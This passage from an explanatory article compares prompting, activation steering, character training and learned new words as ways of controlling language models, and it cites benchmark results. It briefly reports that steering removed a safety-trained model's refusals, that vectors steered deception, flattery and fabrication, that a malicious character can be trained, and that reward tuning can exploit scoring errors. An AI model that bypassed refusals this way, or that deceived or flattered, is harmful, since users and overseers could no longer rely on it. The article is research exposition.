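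A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few at a time. Many of these vectors seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, so they had looked promising for steering the model.

The procedure even favoured the vectors in one respect. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the requests and used the best one on the other half, but they gave prompting only a single attempt. Raising the strength always made answers less relevant to the request. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one. ReFT-r1 was fairly close behind on the smaller model, at 0.57, but fell to 0.52 on the larger one.

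Reading the model's internal states worked much better than changing them. The difference of averages detected whether a text contained a concept slightly more accurately than asking a language model did (0.942 against 0.929, where 0.5 is chance). A vector can therefore detect a concept reliably and still be a poor way to make the model produce it.

Two things limit what AxBench shows about prompting in general. Mentioning a bridge is an easy instruction, and developers train assistants to follow instructions. It is a different matter to get a model to do something its training discourages. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, steering removed the refusals of a model with extra safety training, while forcing its reply to begin with a compliant word did nothing. (Their theorem that no prompt recreates a steered state doesn't settle which method controls the output better.)

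The other limit is that the concepts came from automatic labels on the autoencoder's vectors. A wrong label makes a vector look useless when it may be a good control for something else. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by finding better labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for vectors that were active mainly in posts with a particular tag. They also chose the strength separately for each vector.

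With these labels, autoencoder vectors from several forums steered Gemma 2 about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in AxBench. Prompting still did better, partly because the simpler labels improved it too. Jørgensen and Hansen also removed vectors that scored poorly on a measure linked to steering, then kept only those that best matched a tag, up to 50 at a time. Their result shows that some vectors steer well, which is useful to researchers, but a developer needs a vector for a particular concept. They describe the method as "*controlled* damage of the subject model" and expect this to make it less useful in products.

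### Which traits can be steered, and at what cost

Some traits respond to steering far better than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B. They made each vector from 200 examples and added it at a single layer. GPT-4.1 then judged how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

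| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates or vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes how a model speaks but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. The model evidently had those facts, since a prompt brought them out. Adding one vector at one layer didn't, though Bas and Novak acknowledge that other layers might work better.

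Steered answers were much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. They scored 44.0 for relevance, against about 80 for prompting, and 49.3 for coherence, against about 88. These averages seem to cover all the trials, perhaps including some with the vector set too strong, so a well-chosen strength might do less harm. The damage also makes it hard to interpret one of the paper's more alarming results, that steering raised the score for making things up by more than 60 points over prompting. Assistants resist instructions to invent facts, which would give steering an advantage. But a model producing incoherent output will probably also say more false things, whatever the vector was supposed to represent.

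A fairer way to measure steering is to limit how much it may damage the model's knowledge and reasoning. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this for seven behaviours on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, steering each behaviour up and down. For each of the 56 combinations of behaviour, model and direction, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit, then repeated the measurements at that strength on new questions.

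| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Still working and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

A harmless vector can fail the strict limit by chance, because Raj required strong statistical evidence that the loss was below one point and each test had only about 1,500 questions. Most vectors had a real effect on behaviour, while random vectors of the same size had almost none. The effects were modest, with steering moving the probability of the intended answer to a two-way question by about 12 percentage points on average.

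At the 3-point setting, vectors that stayed within the limit on the three protected tests still lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 10.24 percentage points. Raj used only 64 of these problems, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. The average drop should still concern developers, because they can't test every ability that a vector might harm.

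The effects also carried over unevenly to longer answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, flattery scored 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without it and 2.77 with it added, as intended. But adding and subtracting the vector both slightly raised the score for making things up. A few steered answers still hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens.

All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and newer steering methods may do less damage. But the results don't support the idea that a steering vector can adjust one trait without affecting the rest of the model.

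### Training a character into the model

A company that wants its assistant to be warm or blunt can describe that character in a system prompt or train the model to have it. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method and applies it to 11 characters, ranging from humorous and loving to malicious, on three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights.

The training starts with about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, with these statements in its system prompt, answers a set of questions in character. The small model answers the same questions without that prompt and is then trained to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Finally, the small model generates 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and is trained on them.

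Maiya and colleagues measured the result by giving each model a system prompt with two traits from a list of about 150 and telling it to adopt one without saying which. Another model judged which trait the answer showed. They repeated this 25,000 times to rank the traits each model preferred. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterwards, so very different models had taken on similar characters. But the judge was the same model that had written the training answers, so it may have been especially good at recognising its own idea of each trait.

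The paper reports that the trained characters were harder to break with adversarial prompts than characters set by a system prompt or by steering. Their answers were also more coherent and realistic, with little or no loss on standard tests of ability. This is the clearest case in which another method beats prompting. It fits the evidence that models follow a system prompt less closely over a long conversation and often follow a user's message instead when the two conflict, since a change to the weights applies at every token.

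But the larger model gave good example answers because it followed the ten statements in its system prompt, so training the character mostly made a prompted behaviour permanent. Anthropic's researchers had tried a simpler version in 2021. They wrote a prompt containing 14 sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then trained a second model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the first model gave with it. The second model did about as well as the first did with the prompt.

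Permanence is also a drawback when a company regrets the character it trained. The company can delete a line from a system prompt, but to remove a trained character it has to go back to an earlier version of the weights or train again. The malicious character is presumably hard to correct by prompting for the same reason that the kind ones are.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed a method between prompting and fine-tuning in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They add a word to the model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it, using examples of the behaviour the word should name. They trained one word for answer length and another for variety among answers.

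Users can then put the word into ordinary sentences, which they can't do with a steering vector. Training also gives the word a meaning for that particular model, which could help with the problem that "formality 0.3" has no agreed meaning. The model behaves exactly as before in conversations that don't use the word.

A new word is in effect a soft prompt one token long, so it probably can't add a skill that the model lacks. It also has meaning only for the model that learned it. People have to infer that meaning from the training examples and the model's behavior, and the model may have tied the word to a feature of the examples that nobody noticed, as in Jermyn's case of the positive texts.

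### The case for prompting

In their 2025 position paper *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan argue that researchers undervalue prompting. They say that people first discovered nearly every major ability of language models by trying prompts. People found that models could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. They also found that models reason better in steps, first by showing them worked steps and later by just adding "Let's think step by step". Once such a discovery proved useful, developers built it into training, and people stopped calling it prompting.

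They also respond to the complaint that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the result. A model with little context draws conclusions from whatever it has, including details that people consider meaningless. They imagine a training set in which correct answers to mathematics problems tend to follow a correctly placed comma. A model that responds to the comma is then using real evidence. On this view, sensitivity to wording is a nuisance for users but a good way to find out what a model has learned.

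Prompting also has practical advantages for someone who only wants to control a model. Trying a new prompt takes seconds and needs no training data, special hardware or access beyond a text box, which is all that many commercial models allow. Prompts are also easy to read. A colleague who finds "Do not discuss competitors' prices" in a system prompt can tell what its author wanted, whereas a steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Deleting a prompt restores the model's original behavior exactly.

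Prompting also tends to improve as models do. Its score in AxBench rose by about half when the model grew from 2 to 9 billion weights. In Anthropic's 2021 experiments, the prompt with 14 dialogues helped larger models more than smaller ones. It didn't harm the larger models' ability to write code, but it made the smaller ones worse at it. A developer who relies on prompts gets this improvement with each new model, while one who relies on vectors or fine-tuned weights has to make them again.

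Holtzman and Tan accept that prompting works poorly on small models with little command of language and is a bad tool for exact algorithmic control. They also warn that people can easily mistake their own understanding of a word for the model's.

Their historical argument is about discovering what a model can do, however, and a method that works well for that may not make the model do it every time. For example, a prompt revealed step-by-step reasoning, but developers made it dependable by training models to reason. Prompts themselves work as well as they do because post-training taught models to follow them, which is why Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison in AxBench a little unfair. That matters less to someone choosing a method today, since the models available to them have already had that training.

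Prompting is the sensible first choice for most purposes. It is cheaper than the other methods and easier to read, even where they score higher on benchmarks. The case for the other methods is stronger when a behaviour has to last through long conversations or withstand hostile users, when a program can check the property, or when the model doesn't follow the prompt.

| Method | What it can condition on | Access needed | Main cost | Main failure |
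|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The opening tokens, and other properties only as far as the model links them to such openings | Text input | Extra tokens to process with each request | The model misreads, forgets or overrides the request |
| Fine-tuning with a reward | Any property that someone can score and the model already shows now and then | Weights | Scoring many texts, then training | Exploits errors in the scoring, or generalises in unintended ways |
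| Training with labels | Properties chosen before training | Training text and weights | Labelling all the text, then training | Wrong labels, and no label for a new property |
| Guided sampling | Properties that a program can judge in unfinished text | Token probabilities | Many copies of each text | Few or no copies satisfy a rare condition |
| Activation steering | Traits that contrasting examples bring out | Internal states | Finding a layer and strength for each model and trait | Less relevant answers and lost abilities |
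| Trained character | A manner of speaking and apparent values, described in writing | Weights | Thousands of generated conversations, then training | Hard to undo, and copies the flaws of the model that supplied the examples |
| New word | A concept shown in examples | The model's word vectors, and the means to train one | A small training run for each word | The word means something other than people think |
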